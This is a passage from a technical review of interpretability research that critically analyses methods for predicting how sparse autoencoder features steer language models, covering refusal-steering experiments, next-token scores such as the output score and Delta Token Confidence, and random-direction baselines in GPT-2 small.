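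A feature can also affect the output through attention, the mechanism by which one token draws information from earlier tokens. Liu and Deng multiplied decoder vectors by the next layer's attention weights and found features that should strongly affect where the model attends. Ablating these features changed the attention pattern far more than ablating controls did, although the controls were again matched on decoder norm rather than activation. The logit lens cannot detect this effect because it projects the decoder direction straight onto the vocabulary.

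### Effects that follow from the SAE alone

The encoder–decoder dot product predicts one result of steering exactly. Add $\alpha d_i$ to the residual stream and feed the edited vector back into the same SAE. The encoder's score for feature $j$ becomes

$$w_j\cdot(h+\alpha d_i)+b_j=(w_j\cdot h+b_j)+\alpha\,w_j\cdot d_i.$$

Steering feature $i$ raises feature $j$'s score at the same layer by $\alpha\,w_j\cdot d_i$, and would do so even if every later layer had random weights. Measuring this change therefore tests the SAE and gives no evidence about how the model uses either feature.

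Thresholds make the result look less mechanical, so this is easy to miss. Suppose feature $j$ starts with a score of $-1$, the dot product is 0.8, and the SAE sets every score below 2 to zero.

| Strength | Score for feature $j$ | Activation | Activation per unit of strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 7 | 7 | 0.7 |

The feature's score rises by 0.8 per unit of steering strength throughout, although the feature seems not to respond at first and then to become more sensitive as the strength increases. The measured sensitivity depends on the starting score, the threshold and the chosen strength, and approaches 0.8 as the strength grows. In a TopK SAE, it also depends on how the edit changes the scores of competing features, which can also be calculated within the SAE.

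A feature's activation at a later layer reflects what the layers in between compute, but it also still depends directly on the steering vector. The residual stream carries $\alpha d_i$ forward, which adds $\alpha\,w'_j\cdot d_i$ to the score of a later-layer feature with encoder direction $w'_j$. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* edits Gemma 2 2B at layer 12 and reads the other features at layer 16, so the changes it measures combine this direct contribution with whatever the layers in between have added. Subtracting $\alpha\,w'_j\cdot d_i$ from the change in the encoder's score, before the threshold is applied, would isolate the response of those layers.

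### Do crowded features need less steering?

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan and colleagues tried to use decoder directions to predict how much steering a feature needs. They measured this with the minimum strength $\alpha^*$ from the first section, using a 10-point rise in refusals as the threshold. They tested strengths of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 on 100 prompts about safety-relevant topics.

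They first ranked features by how much more often each fired on such prompts than on neutral text, and kept the top 300. They then discarded features that barely changed the next-token probabilities when clamped, which left 75 to 300 features in each setting.

Two measures describe how crowded each feature's decoder direction is. Maximum cosine is its cosine with the closest other decoder direction, and neighbour density is its average cosine with the 50 closest. The table gives the rank correlation between neighbour density and $\alpha^*$. A negative value means crowded features tended to need less steering. Features that did not reach the threshold at any tested strength are called censored.

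| Model, layer and SAE width | Features | Censored | Mean $\alpha^*$ (uncensored) | Correlation, all features | Correlation, uncensored only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20, 16K | 100 | 12 | 3.39 | −0.21 | −0.29 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20, 65K | 100 | 11 | 3.39 | −0.39 | −0.44 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22, 16K | 100 | 27 | 3.84 | −0.22 | −0.51 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20, 16K | 75 | 2 | 4.25 | −0.52 | −0.55 |
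| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36, 16K | 100 | 46 | 4.83 | −0.26 | −0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15, 131K | 300 | 0 | 6.11 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23, 131K | 300 | 0 | 6.71 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18, 32K | 113 | 15 | not given | +0.28 | about 0 |

Maximum cosine gave broadly similar correlations, between −0.16 and −0.49, for the uncensored features in the table's Gemma and Llama settings. Khan and colleagues also tested layer 24 of the 2B model, but steering there produced so much incoherent text that they left it out of their main analysis. The correlation at that layer was weak and could be due to chance.

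The relationship in the Gemma models is unlikely to be due to chance. Shuffling the crowding measures among features rarely produced correlations larger than about 0.2 in size. Density also predicted $\alpha^*$ better than a small steering test did. With the wider SAE on the 2B model, the correlation with $\alpha^*$ was −0.44 for density and −0.34 for the rise in refusals at a steering strength of 1.

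Predicting the actual value of $\alpha^*$ went much worse. Khan and colleagues fitted a regression on the crowding measures and a measure of how often features fire together, then tested it on held-out features. The cross-validated $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average, was between −0.005 and 0.068 in four Gemma settings. At layer 36 of the 9B model it was −0.70, much worse than guessing the average. They attribute the poor fit to the coarse grid of strengths, but the rank correlations use the same coarse values, so the grid can't be the whole explanation. In the setting where the correlation was −0.55, the held-out $R^2$ was 0.025, whereas a linear correlation of that size would give an $R^2$ of about 0.30 within the sample.

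### Why crowding might matter

Khan and colleagues suggest that steering a crowded feature also steers its neighbours. They argue that if two decoder directions have a cosine of $c$, adding $\alpha$ times one of them shifts the other by about $\alpha c$, and that neighbours related to refusal then amplify the effect.

This explanation is wrong because neighbour density is a property of the SAE, not the model. Additive steering changes the residual stream to $h+\alpha d_i$, and the model's response depends only on that vector. Deleting every neighbour of feature $i$ from the dictionary would change its neighbour density but leave the steered model's output exactly the same. The shift of $\alpha c$ might appear when the SAE encodes the edited residual stream, but even there the correct amount comes from the encoder–decoder dot product rather than the decoder cosine.

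The results for the two SAE widths at layer 20 of the 2B model fit this objection. Average neighbour density rose from 0.19 in the narrower SAE to 0.32 in the wider one, but mean $\alpha^*$ was 3.39 in both, and the number of censored features was almost the same. If crowding itself made steering easier, features in the wider SAE should have needed less steering. Khan and colleagues conclude that ease of steering depends on how crowded a feature is relative to other features in the same SAE.

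A more plausible explanation is that crowded features in this sample tend to point towards refusal. In one setting, the researchers averaged the decoder directions of the selected features and called the result the refusal direction. The neighbours of easy-to-steer features had an average cosine of 0.129 with this direction, against 0.038 for the neighbours of hard-to-steer features. By the gradient formula, a feature has a strong effect on refusal if its direction aligns with the gradient of refusal. If many refusal-related features sit close together, a feature in that cluster will have close neighbours and a low $\alpha^*$, even if those neighbours don't affect how it steers.

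*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) provides similar evidence. It trained a linear classifier to detect sentiment from Gemma 2 2B's activations, then compared the classifier's direction with those of SAE features. The most similar features consistently ranked near the top under several methods for choosing features to steer. This comparison doesn't measure steering effects, and the classifier needs activations as well as weights. But it suggests checking, in the refusal experiment, whether density still predicts $\alpha^*$ among features with the same cosine to the refusal direction. If it doesn't, density should not help find features that steer other behaviours.

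The correlations are harder to generalise because Khan and colleagues picked features for their association with unsafe prompts and removed those with little causal effect. A random feature from the dictionary might not affect refusal at all, however crowded its direction. In Llama, the causal test removed none of the 300 features, so they were selected only for their association with unsafe prompts.

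It is also unclear how well selecting features by their association with unsafe prompts worked. At layer 20 of the 9B model, 59 of the 75 selected features never fired on the 99 reference prompts, which came from the same pool as the prompts used for selection. If both steps measured activation in the same way, these features cannot have fired more often on unsafe prompts than on neutral text. Because so many features never fired, the paper could also learn little from how often features fire together.

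### How censoring changes the result

The strongest correlations in the table come from leaving out the censored features, which were the hardest to steer. At layer 22 of the 2B model, the correlation is −0.51 without the 27 censored features and −0.22 with them. If crowding predicted $\alpha^*$ across the whole range, these features should be among the least crowded, and including them should not weaken the correlation so much.

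In an invented example, four features have neighbour densities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15 and need steering strengths of 2, 3, 5 and 10 to reach the threshold, so the rank correlation between density and strength is −1. A fifth feature has a density of 0.35 and never reaches the threshold. Ranking it as the hardest to steer changes the correlation to 0.

In Qwen3-8B, including the censored features changes the sign of the correlation, which is +0.28 over all features. This means crowded features were more likely to fail. Khan and colleagues correctly say that crowding predicts whether a feature can be steered at all, but someone who used the Gemma result to pick crowded features in Qwen would have picked more of the failures.

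The paper also excludes censored features when it tests whether crowding separates easy features, with an $\alpha^*$ of 3 or less, from hard ones, so the hard group contains only features that eventually reached the threshold. The score is the probability that the method ranks a random easy feature above a random hard one, where 0.5 is chance. It ranges from 0.61 to 0.82 across the Gemma and Llama settings. A researcher screening new features could not make the same exclusion, because they would not know in advance which features would never reach the threshold.

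The threshold also affects how many features are censored. With the wider SAE on the 2B model, 3% of features are censored when the required rise is 5 points, and 30% when it is 20 points. The slope measure from the first section, which *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) also uses, avoids this problem because it gives every steering vector a value. However, it does not show how large an effect a vector can reach.

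### Errors in the measured strength

The grid is too coarse to rank features finely. At layer 20 of the 2B model, 87 of the 88 uncensored features in the narrower SAE had an $\alpha^*$ of 2, 3 or 5. A feature that needs 3.1 is recorded as 5, as is one that needs 4.9, while a feature that needs 2.9 is recorded as 3.

The refusal classifier searched outputs for phrases such as "I cannot". On 160 outputs that an independent judge also labeled, it was almost always right when it flagged a refusal, but it found only 57.5% of the refusals. If it misses the same share at every steering strength, a measured rise of 10 percentage points corresponds to a true rise of about 17, so the reported $\alpha^*$ is too high for the intended threshold.

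Khan and colleagues argue that these errors make the measured relationship with crowding weaker than the true one. That would follow if the errors were unrelated to crowding, but they may not be. Features in a dense refusal cluster might produce stock phrases, while isolated features might produce refusals in other words. The classifier would then count the stock refusals and miss the others, so crowded features would appear easier to steer even if the true refusal rates were equal.

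The classifier is least reliable at high strengths, where outputs often break down into repetition. Its agreement with the judge fell to 60% at a strength of 10 and 50% at a strength of 20. The researchers removed degenerate outputs, about 24% of the total at layer 20, before computing refusal rates. Some censored features may therefore have greatly changed the model's behaviour without producing countable refusals.

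### Which model is easier to steer?

At layer 20, 2 of 75 features in the 9B model were censored, compared with 12 of 100 in the 2B model with the narrower SAE. Khan and colleagues call the 9B model "dramatically more steerable" on this basis. But its mean $\alpha^*$ is higher (4.25 compared with 3.39), which suggests it is less steerable, and the median is 3 in both models.

The means and the censoring rates rank the two models differently because the means omit censored features, and the 2B model has more of them. If each censored feature counts as 20, the lowest value it could have, the mean becomes 4.67 for the 9B model and 5.38 for the 2B model, so the 9B model looks easier to steer on both measures. Any higher value would widen the gap.

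This still doesn't show that larger models are easier to steer. Layer 20 is 48% of the way through the 9B model but 77% of the way through the 2B model, and in both models, the deeper of the layers with reported counts had more censored features. The difference in depth could also explain why crowding correlated more strongly with $\alpha^*$ in the 9B model.

The same coefficient may also steer two models with different strength. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) measured average residual norms of about 1,577 in a Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model at the layers it steered. A vector of length 10 is 29% of the norm in the Llama model, but about 1% in the Gemma model and less than 1% in the Qwen model. Khan and colleagues note that the residual norm scales the force of a fixed coefficient, and give norms of about 75 and 188 for layers 22 and 24 of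 the 2B model. Their formula for the edit contains no such factor, so it is unclear whether a coefficient of 3 adds a vector of the same length at both layers.

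## Scores based on the next token

Steering a feature and running the model shows how the later layers respond, which the weights alone do not show. Reading only the next-token probabilities takes little compute, because each feature needs one run on a short prompt and no generated text. Arad and colleagues designed one such score, the output score, to find features that steer well. They paired it with an input score, which compares the tokens that activate a feature with the tokens that its decoder direction should promote.

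### How the two scores work

Both scores use a list $L$ of 20 tokens, the ones with the highest logit lens scores for the feature's decoder direction.

For the input score, Arad and colleagues took 20 to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature from Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features. In each sentence they noted the token where the activation peaks. If $T$ is the collection of these peak tokens, the input score is the share of them that are on the list:

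$$S_{\text{in}}=\frac{|\{t\in T: t\in L\}|}{|T|}.$$

If the peak token is on the list in 37 of 45 sentences, the score is 0.82. The layer 8 feature whose lens tokens are spellings of "primary" has this score, while the layer 22 "hair" feature scores 0.

The output score requires steering:

1. The model reads "In my experience,", a prompt meant to favour no topic.
2. At the SAE's layer, the researcher raises the tested feature's activation by 10 times the strongest feature activation, and lets the rest of the model run.
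3. The researcher finds the token from $L$ that ranks highest in the next-token distribution, and records its rank $r$ and probability $p$.
4. The researcher computes $P=(1-r/|V|)\,p$, where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary, and subtracts the value of $P$ for the unsteered model.

Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. Suppose that "hair" is the highest-ranked token from the list in both runs. Without steering it has rank 9,000 and a probability of 0.000002, and with steering it has rank 1 and a probability of 0.62. Then

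$$S_{\text{out}}=\Big(1-\tfrac{1}{256{,}000}\Big)0.62-\Big(1-\tfrac{9{,}000}{256{,}000}\Big)0.000002\approx 0.62.$$

The unsteered term is negligible here, and Arad and colleagues skip the unsteered run when the prompt is neutral. The rank weighting is also negligible, because it lowers $P$ by only $rp/|V|$, where $r$ is the token's rank and $p$ is its probability. At least $r$ tokens, including the token itself, have a probability of $p$ or more, so $rp$ is at most 1 and the reduction is at most $1/|V|$, or about 0.000004. In practice, the output score is the probability of the most likely lens token after steering. It was 0.808 for the actual "hair" feature and 0.000005 for the "primary" feature.

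### The pattern across layers

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B (2,600 features) and 9B (4,200 features). In the first half of each model, input scores tended to be high and output scores were near zero. In the last third, output scores rose and input scores fell to near zero. Both scores were low in the layers between. Very few features scored high on both.

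Arad and colleagues conclude that features in early layers mainly detect patterns in the input and those in late layers mainly influence the output, while those in the middle may have intermediate roles. But part of this difference between layers follows from how they define the scores.

If the edit happens right before the output, the steered logits are $W_U^{\top}\mathrm{LN}(h+\alpha d_i)$. The final normalisation discards the length of its input, so as $\alpha$ grows these logits approach $W_U^{\top}\mathrm{LN}(d_i)$, the feature's lens scores. At a high enough strength, the most likely token is the top lens token whatever the prompt. Steering at 10 times the feature's strongest activation may come close to this limit. If the decoder vector has length 1 and the strongest activation is 40% of the residual norm, the edit adds a vector four times as long as the residual stream. If the two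 are orthogonal, the added vector makes up 97% of the length after normalisation. A high output score in the last layer then mainly means that the feature's lens scores strongly favour one token, which a researcher could work out from the weights. At earlier layers, the score does give information that can't be worked out from the weights in this way.

High input scores in early layers can also be explained by Gemma 2's use of the same vectors to represent tokens at the input and to score them at the output. A layer 1 feature that detects "cleared" probably has a decoder direction close to that token's input vector, which would put "cleared" at the top of its logit lens list whether or not steering promotes the word. Arad and colleagues respond to the objection that the lens is often uninterpretable in early layers by pointing out that many early features have coherent lens tokens, with high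 input scores even in layers 0 and 1. Their evidence supports using the lens to identify what an early feature detects, but not what it makes the model write. Llama 3.1 8B has separate input and output vectors, and the early features there that Liu and Deng could interpret only by their input tokens would probably have low input scores, even though they are detectors.

A feature in the middle layers may steer strongly despite a low score, because its effects may reach the output through later computation and favour tokens that are not on the lens list. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) edited a Llama model at a middle layer and found that this changed which SAE features fired at later layers in a structured way. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, which steered strongly, also came from a middle layer.

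The relationship between depth and steering can also reverse when steering is measured by behaviour. Khan and colleagues used a test modelled on the output score to discard features with little causal effect. Among the features that passed in Gemma 2 9B, far more failed to reach the refusal threshold at layer 36 than at layer 20. Subtracting the directions of the layer 36 features at a strength of 20 still lowered refusals substantially, so these features did affect behaviour. The same coefficient may be a weaker edit at layer 36, but a late-layer feature that passes a next-token test may still be a poor choice for changing the model's behaviour.

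### Does filtering by output score improve steering?

To test the output score, Arad and colleagues steered each feature while the model wrote up to 20 tokens after each of 50 short openings, such as "She saw a". They measured generation success, the average number of times any of the feature's 20 lens tokens appears in a continuation. They then removed features with output scores below various thresholds and averaged generation success over the rest.

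| Features kept | Mean generation success |
|---|---|
| All layers, no filter | 0.5–0.6 |
| All layers, output score of at least 0.9 | 1.1–1.4 |
| Later layers, no filter | about 0.8 |
| Later layers, highest output scores only | 1.1–1.4 |

A threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features and raised mean generation success by about 0.4. Removing the same number of features at random, averaged over ten draws, made no significant difference.

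Random removal shows that the gain doesn't come simply from having fewer features, but it leaves the mix of layers unchanged, while the filter removes mostly early features. The rows for later layers (16–25 in the smaller model and 24–41 in the larger one) help control for this difference. Keeping only these layers, without any scoring, raises generation success to about 0.8, and this increase is between a quarter and a half of the total gain. The rest of the gain is evidence that the output score adds information beyond a preference for late layers. Depth still varies within these ranges, so a stricter control would randomly remove as many features from each layer as the filter does.

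The test also reuses the lens tokens. A feature gets a high output score if steering promotes a token from its list, and generation success then depends on whether tokens from the same list appear in the text. The result shows that promotion on one prompt carries over to other prompts and to longer text. One of the 50 openings is "In my experience," itself, but this overlap is too small to matter much. The result doesn't show that features with low scores steer weakly, because generation success would miss any effect on other words. Filtering also raised scores on the AxBench benchmark, where a language model rates the text for a described concept, so the benefit doesn't come only from counting the same tokens twice.

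### When repetition counts as success

Under strong steering, the "hair" feature made the model write "hair" over and over. If each repetition counts, a 20-token continuation could have a generation success of nearly 20. To guard against this when choosing each feature's steering strength, Arad and colleagues discarded any strength at which generation success exceeded 3, a limit they chose from early experiments, and then picked the remaining strength with the highest ratio of generation success to perplexity. Perplexity, computed here with Gemma 2 9B, is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, and it is high when a text is hard to predict.

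The limit of 3 removes the worst cases, but it applies to the average over all 50 continuations. If 16 of them repeat a lens token nine times and the other 34 never use one, the average is 2.88 and the strength passes.

Dividing generation success by perplexity may even favour repetition, because a language model soon gives the repeated word a high probability. Suppose a continuation consists of "hair" 20 times, and Gemma 2 9B gives the word a probability of 0.001 the first time, 0.05 the second and 0.8 each time after that. Its perplexity is about 2, while a fluent sentence in which the typical token has a probability of 0.1 has a perplexity of 10. At equal generation success, the repetitive text would score about five times as high. Dividing by perplexity does penalise text that jumps between unrelated words. Khan and colleagues handled the two problems separately, with a limit on perplexity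 and a rule that flags any token repeated more than 15 times in a row.

Arad and colleagues show sample continuations for three features with high input scores and output scores of zero, and steering has no visible effect in any of them. All three samples use a steering factor of 0.2, the lowest they tried. If a feature never produces its lens tokens, the ratio used to choose the strength is zero at every strength, so it can't be used to choose between them. The samples therefore don't show what stronger steering with these features would do.

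### Strong effects that score near zero

The output score barely reflects the effect of the "primary" feature, because the feature makes the model repeat "school", which is evidently not on the feature's lens list. The same would happen with a feature for months that made the model write a year.

Some features with high scores on both measures seem to work in the same way. A layer 18 feature in Gemma 2 2B has "contact" as its top lens token, and steering it made the model write "lenses" repeatedly. Another, at layer 20, has "missions" as its top lens token, and steering it produced "statement". These features have output scores of 0.215 and 0.299 because "lenses" and "statement" are further down their lists. Whether such a feature counts as an output feature can therefore depend on which related words are among its 20 lens tokens.

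Arad and colleagues noticed the pattern and tested it with pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. When features had high input scores, the lens tokens that appeared in the steered text tended to be words that often occur with the top lens token, whether the features' output scores were high or low. They suggest that features with high input and output scores may therefore be less suitable for steering. The evidence is limited to the 100 to 200 word pairs per model that had precomputed values, but it fits the examples. The pattern also means that a high output score alone doesn't guarantee that a feature will make the model write about the concept at the top of its list.

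Jørgensen and Hansen independently tested the output score as a filter. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and looked for SAE features whose activations predicted the tags that users had given each post. They then kept only features with output scores above 0.001. Leaving out this filter made only a modest difference to how well the selected features steered. Even without it, the selected features steered better than random ones when both sets kept their original Neuronpedia labels.

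This result conflicts with Arad and colleagues' conclusion that input activations are poor predictors of which features steer well. The studies may disagree because they measured different things. A feature can detect its concept well and still have a low input score if its lens tokens differ from the words that activate it. Jørgensen and Hansen measured detection directly, with labelled posts. If a researcher has such labels, the output score may add little.

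### Δ Token Confidence

A score can avoid the lens list by measuring only the shape of the next-token distribution. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, define the token confidence of a distribution $p$ from its $k$ highest probabilities $p_{(1)},\dots,p_{(k)}$:

$$C_k(p)=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln p_{(j)}.$$

Despite the name, a lower value means that the model is more confident. Δ Token Confidence is the value with the feature amplified minus the value without:

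$$\Delta C_k=C_k(p_{\text{steered}})-C_k(p_{\text{base}}).$$

Wang and colleagues used $k=1$, a strength factor of 10 and the prompt "From my experience,". With $k=1$, the formula reduces to the logarithm of a ratio,

$$\Delta C_1=\ln\frac{\max_t p_{\text{base}}(t)}{\max_t p_{\text{steered}}(t)}.$$

They select features whose $\Delta C_1$ is far from zero in either direction. The table compares this score with the output score for four invented features. Without steering, the most likely next token is "I", with a probability of 0.30.

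| What steering does | Highest probability after steering | Output score | $\Delta C_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the lens token "hair" to 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.73 |
| Raises "school", not a lens token, to 0.55 | 0.55 | about 0 | −0.61 |
| Raises the lens token "hair" to 0.30 and lowers "I" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Spreads the probability over many tokens | 0.02 | at most 0.02 | +2.71 |

The output score is high only when steering promotes an expected token. Δ Token Confidence is almost the same for the "hair" and "school" features in the first two rows, so it can find features whose effects depend on later layers. But it does not detect the change in the third row, where "hair" replaces "I" as the most likely token at the same probability. Its most extreme value is for the feature that leaves the model without a clear prediction.

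Ranking features by the absolute size of $\Delta C_1$ would put those that disrupt the model's predictions first, because the score can rise much further than it can fall. When the starting probability is 0.30, sharpening the distribution can lower $\Delta C_1$ to −1.2 at most, while flattening it can raise $\Delta C_1$ to about 11 with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. The procedure in the paper's appendix ranks increases and decreases separately, so features that sharpen the distribution have a chance of being selected.

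It is also unclear which edit the score measures. In the main text, the edit amplifies one feature's activation and leaves the others unchanged, but in the appendix it sets the others to zero. In both, it multiplies the tested feature's activation by 10. If the code does this literally, any feature with zero activation on the short prompt stays at zero, so all such features get the same score. Some features that Wang and colleagues regard as having little effect on the distribution might then just be inactive on this prompt.

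### Which score selects better features?

Wang and colleagues compared the two scores on 90 SAEs they trained for three models. They measured the steered text with AxBench's combined rating, which runs from 0 to 2.

| Model | No selection | Selected by output score | Selected by Δ Token Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

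Selecting features by output score improves on no selection by 71 to 80%, and selecting them by Δ Token Confidence does better in all three models. Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but the averages in the table give improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%. Averaging the percentage gains of individual SAEs could give a higher figure, because an SAE with a very low starting score can have a very large percentage gain.

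The comparison probably overstates the advantage of Δ Token Confidence. For each SAE, Wang and colleagues steered with several candidate sets of features, for example the top one to five in each direction or the most extreme 1 to 20%, and kept the set that performed best. The best of several noisy results tends to overstate the true performance. If nine sets all had a true score of 0.25 and independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of them would score about 0.32 on average. The real sets overlap, so the bias should be smaller. Wang and colleagues describe matching the size of the sets for the output score, but that doesn't ensure that they tried equally many sets for it. Evaluating the selected sets on new prompts would remove the bias.

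The choice of layers also puts the output score at a disadvantage. All the SAEs come from layers a little under halfway through their models, where Arad and colleagues found low output scores for most features. When scores are close to zero, their ranking may depend on tiny differences in probability. Δ Token Confidence may be the better choice at these layers, but the results don't show which score would work better near the end of a model, where output scores vary more.

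### One prompt and one strength

Both scores come from a single prompt, so they don't measure how much a feature's effect depends on context. A feature that promotes nouns might need much more strength after "In my experience,", where the model gives high probability to words that start a clause, than after "She saw a". *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* includes a stability score, which measures how consistent the direction of a feature's steering effect is across contexts. A feature with a high output score and low stability might promote its lens tokens on the scoring prompt but have a different effect on other prompts.

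Using more prompts would take more compute. Arad and colleagues needed about 6 seconds per feature on one GPU, so scoring all 16,000 features of one SAE on a single prompt takes about 27 hours. A practical compromise would be to score every feature on one prompt and then test the few hundred highest-scoring features on more prompts.

Scoring every feature at a single high strength hides how much steering each one needs, because a feature that reaches its full effect at a factor of 2 can score the same as one that needs a factor of 10. In three examples from Arad and colleagues, a "crime" feature with an output score of 0.451 worked best at a factor of 1.6, a "profile" feature with a score of 0.734 at 4, and an "activism" feature with a score of 0.142 at 6. All three factors are well below the factor of 10 used for scoring. The output score is therefore closer to a measure of the largest effect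 a feature can have on its lens tokens than to the steering sensitivity $S$ from the first section. Adding a run at a factor of 1 would help separate features that respond to a small edit from those that respond only to a large one.

Arad and colleagues note that they studied only Gemma 2 models, only SAEs trained on the residual stream, and only one feature at a time. The last limit matters when a researcher wants to steer with several features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* tested methods that score each feature and steer with the highest-ranked ones together. Some random subsets of the top-ranked features steered better than the highest-ranked set. With enough random draws, a few would look better by luck, so this comparison also needs new prompts. We should still expect some real differences, because two features that promote the same token may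 add little to each other, and a feature with a modest score may strengthen another one's effect. A ranking of individual features therefore can't identify the best combination.

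## Comparison with random directions and random features

The scores in the previous section compare features with one another. They don't show whether steering with a feature has more effect than adding an arbitrary vector of the same length. Suppose steering with a feature changes the next-token distribution by a KL divergence of 0.30. That is 15 times the effect of random vectors of the same length if they average 0.02, but only 1.2 times the effect of a more realistic kind of random vector that averages 0.25. In 2024, a series of experiments on GPT-2 small showed how much the kind of random vector affects this comparison.

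### The first baselines

The simplest random direction is isotropic, which a researcher makes by drawing each coordinate independently from the same normal distribution and rescaling the vector to the required length. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) recounts that Wes Gurnee used isotropic directions in March 2024 to test SAE reconstructions. He replaced activations with their reconstructions, and then with random points at the same distance from the original. The reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities far more, and he called the SAE's errors pathological. A month later, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic found that SAE feature directions also changed the output more than isotropic ones.

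Both comparisons have a weakness because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. For example, activations in a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions might have a variance of 100 along ten directions and 1 along the other 990. An isotropic vector would have on average 1% of its squared length in those ten directions, while a random vector with the same covariance as the activations would have about half. If the later layers respond only to the ten directions, in proportion to squared length, a feature with a quarter of its squared length there has 25 times the effect of an isotropic vector, but only about half the effect of a covariance-matched one.

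In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) noticed that isotropic directions had unusually weak effects and switched to covariance-matched ones. They edited the residual stream near the start of GPT-2 small, at the last token of ten-token texts. In one version, they rotated the activation towards a random one while keeping its length fixed. The output barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, a flat stretch they call an activation plateau. When they started from a random point instead of a real activation, the output began to change immediately.

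The comparison of starting points matters because a flat start proves little by itself when the readout is KL divergence. KL divergence is zero without an edit and can't be negative, so a smooth curve of KL divergence against steering strength always starts with a slope of zero. For a small edit of length $\alpha$ along a unit direction $d$,

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\alpha^2\,d^{\top}F\,d,$$

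where the matrix $F$ depends on the context and describes how strongly the output responds to each direction. Doubling a small edit therefore quadruples the KL divergence, even in a model with no plateau. The distance between the edited and unedited activations at a late layer doesn't have this problem, because it normally grows in proportion to a small edit. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, used this distance as their main readout because they found that KL plots obscure the plateaus.

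Heimersheim and Mendel had expected plateaus on theoretical grounds. A model that represents more features than it has dimensions must give them overlapping directions, so each active feature slightly activates others. Later layers need some way to suppress this interference. An edit in a random direction spreads over many features and may stay below the threshold for each one, whereas an edit along a single feature's direction should cross that feature's threshold sooner. Heimersheim and Mendel's post also acknowledges a simpler possible explanation, which is that GPT-2 may just behave oddly on activations unlike those it normally produces.

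To test the prediction about directions, they moved one real activation towards another, assuming that two real activations differ by a limited number of features. The output changed sooner than when they moved towards a covariance-matched random activation. This looked like evidence that the model is especially sensitive to feature directions.

### Why subtracting the original activation inflates the effect

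Moving from an activation $h$ towards another activation $x$ also removes part of $h$. If the edit covers a share $s$ of the distance, the result is

$$h+s(x-h)=(1-s)\,h+s\,x.$$

Moving $h$ toward $x$ with $s=0.5$ removes half of the original activation, while an edit along an SAE feature's decoder direction adds the feature and leaves the rest of $h$ in place. This makes the comparison between the two edits unfair. If $h$ and $x$ deviate from the average activation by equal amounts in orthogonal directions, the edit toward $x$ makes a 45-degree angle with the direction that erases $h$'s deviation, so half of the edit's squared length goes into erasing what distinguishes the current context.

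Lee and Heimersheim avoided this by using the difference between two activations that are both unrelated to $h$. They call these directions "mixtures" and call directions that subtract $h$ "differences".

| Direction | Formula | Source of the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | random $d$ | None |
| Covariance-matched difference | $x-h$ | A normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations |
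| Real difference | $x-h$ | Another text |
| Covariance-matched mixture | $x_1-x_2$ | Two draws from that normal distribution |
| Real mixture | $x_1-x_2$ | Two other texts |

The experiment added each direction to the residual stream at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, at every token of 16,000 sequences of 128 tokens (about 2 million tokens). The edits ranged in length from 0 to 101, and the measure of their effect was the mean KL divergence between the next-token distributions with and without the edit. Real activations from different texts are 81.59 apart on average at this layer, so the longest edits exceed that distance.

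Differences changed the output more than mixtures did, whether the activations were real or random. Covariance-matched mixtures had more effect than isotropic directions. Real and covariance-matched mixtures had almost the same effect, although real differences had changed the output more than covariance-matched differences. Lee and Heimersheim conclude that subtracting the original activation probably influenced the earlier result. This explanation is incomplete, because both kinds of difference subtract $h$. But if real activations had more effect because they contain true features, real mixtures should also have had more effect than covariance-matched ones. In September 2024, Heimersheim added a note to the original post saying that he was less confident in its result about directions.

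Reconstruction errors also looked less unusual against the new baseline. At layer 6, replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the output about as much as a covariance-matched mixture of the same length. At other layers, the two effects were generally closer than the isotropic comparison had suggested, but the match varied considerably. This result removes the reason to think that SAE errors are much more harmful than other realistic edits of the same length, but dropping the error term during steering still changes the output as much as before.

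### Do SAE features beat the better baseline?

For each sequence, Lee and Heimersheim picked random SAE features that fire on some texts but not on that sequence, and added the features' decoder directions. They compared ordinary SAEs with two kinds of end-to-end SAE. Both kinds learn to preserve the model's output when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and the second also learns to preserve the activations at later layers.

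Features from all three kinds of SAE had more effect than isotropic directions. Whether they also had more effect than the covariance-matched mixture depended on the kind of SAE and its L0, the average number of features active at a token. Within each kind, features from SAEs with a lower L0 had stronger effects. Testing only against isotropic directions could therefore make SAE features seem special in every case, even though features from some of the SAEs had no more effect than the mixture.

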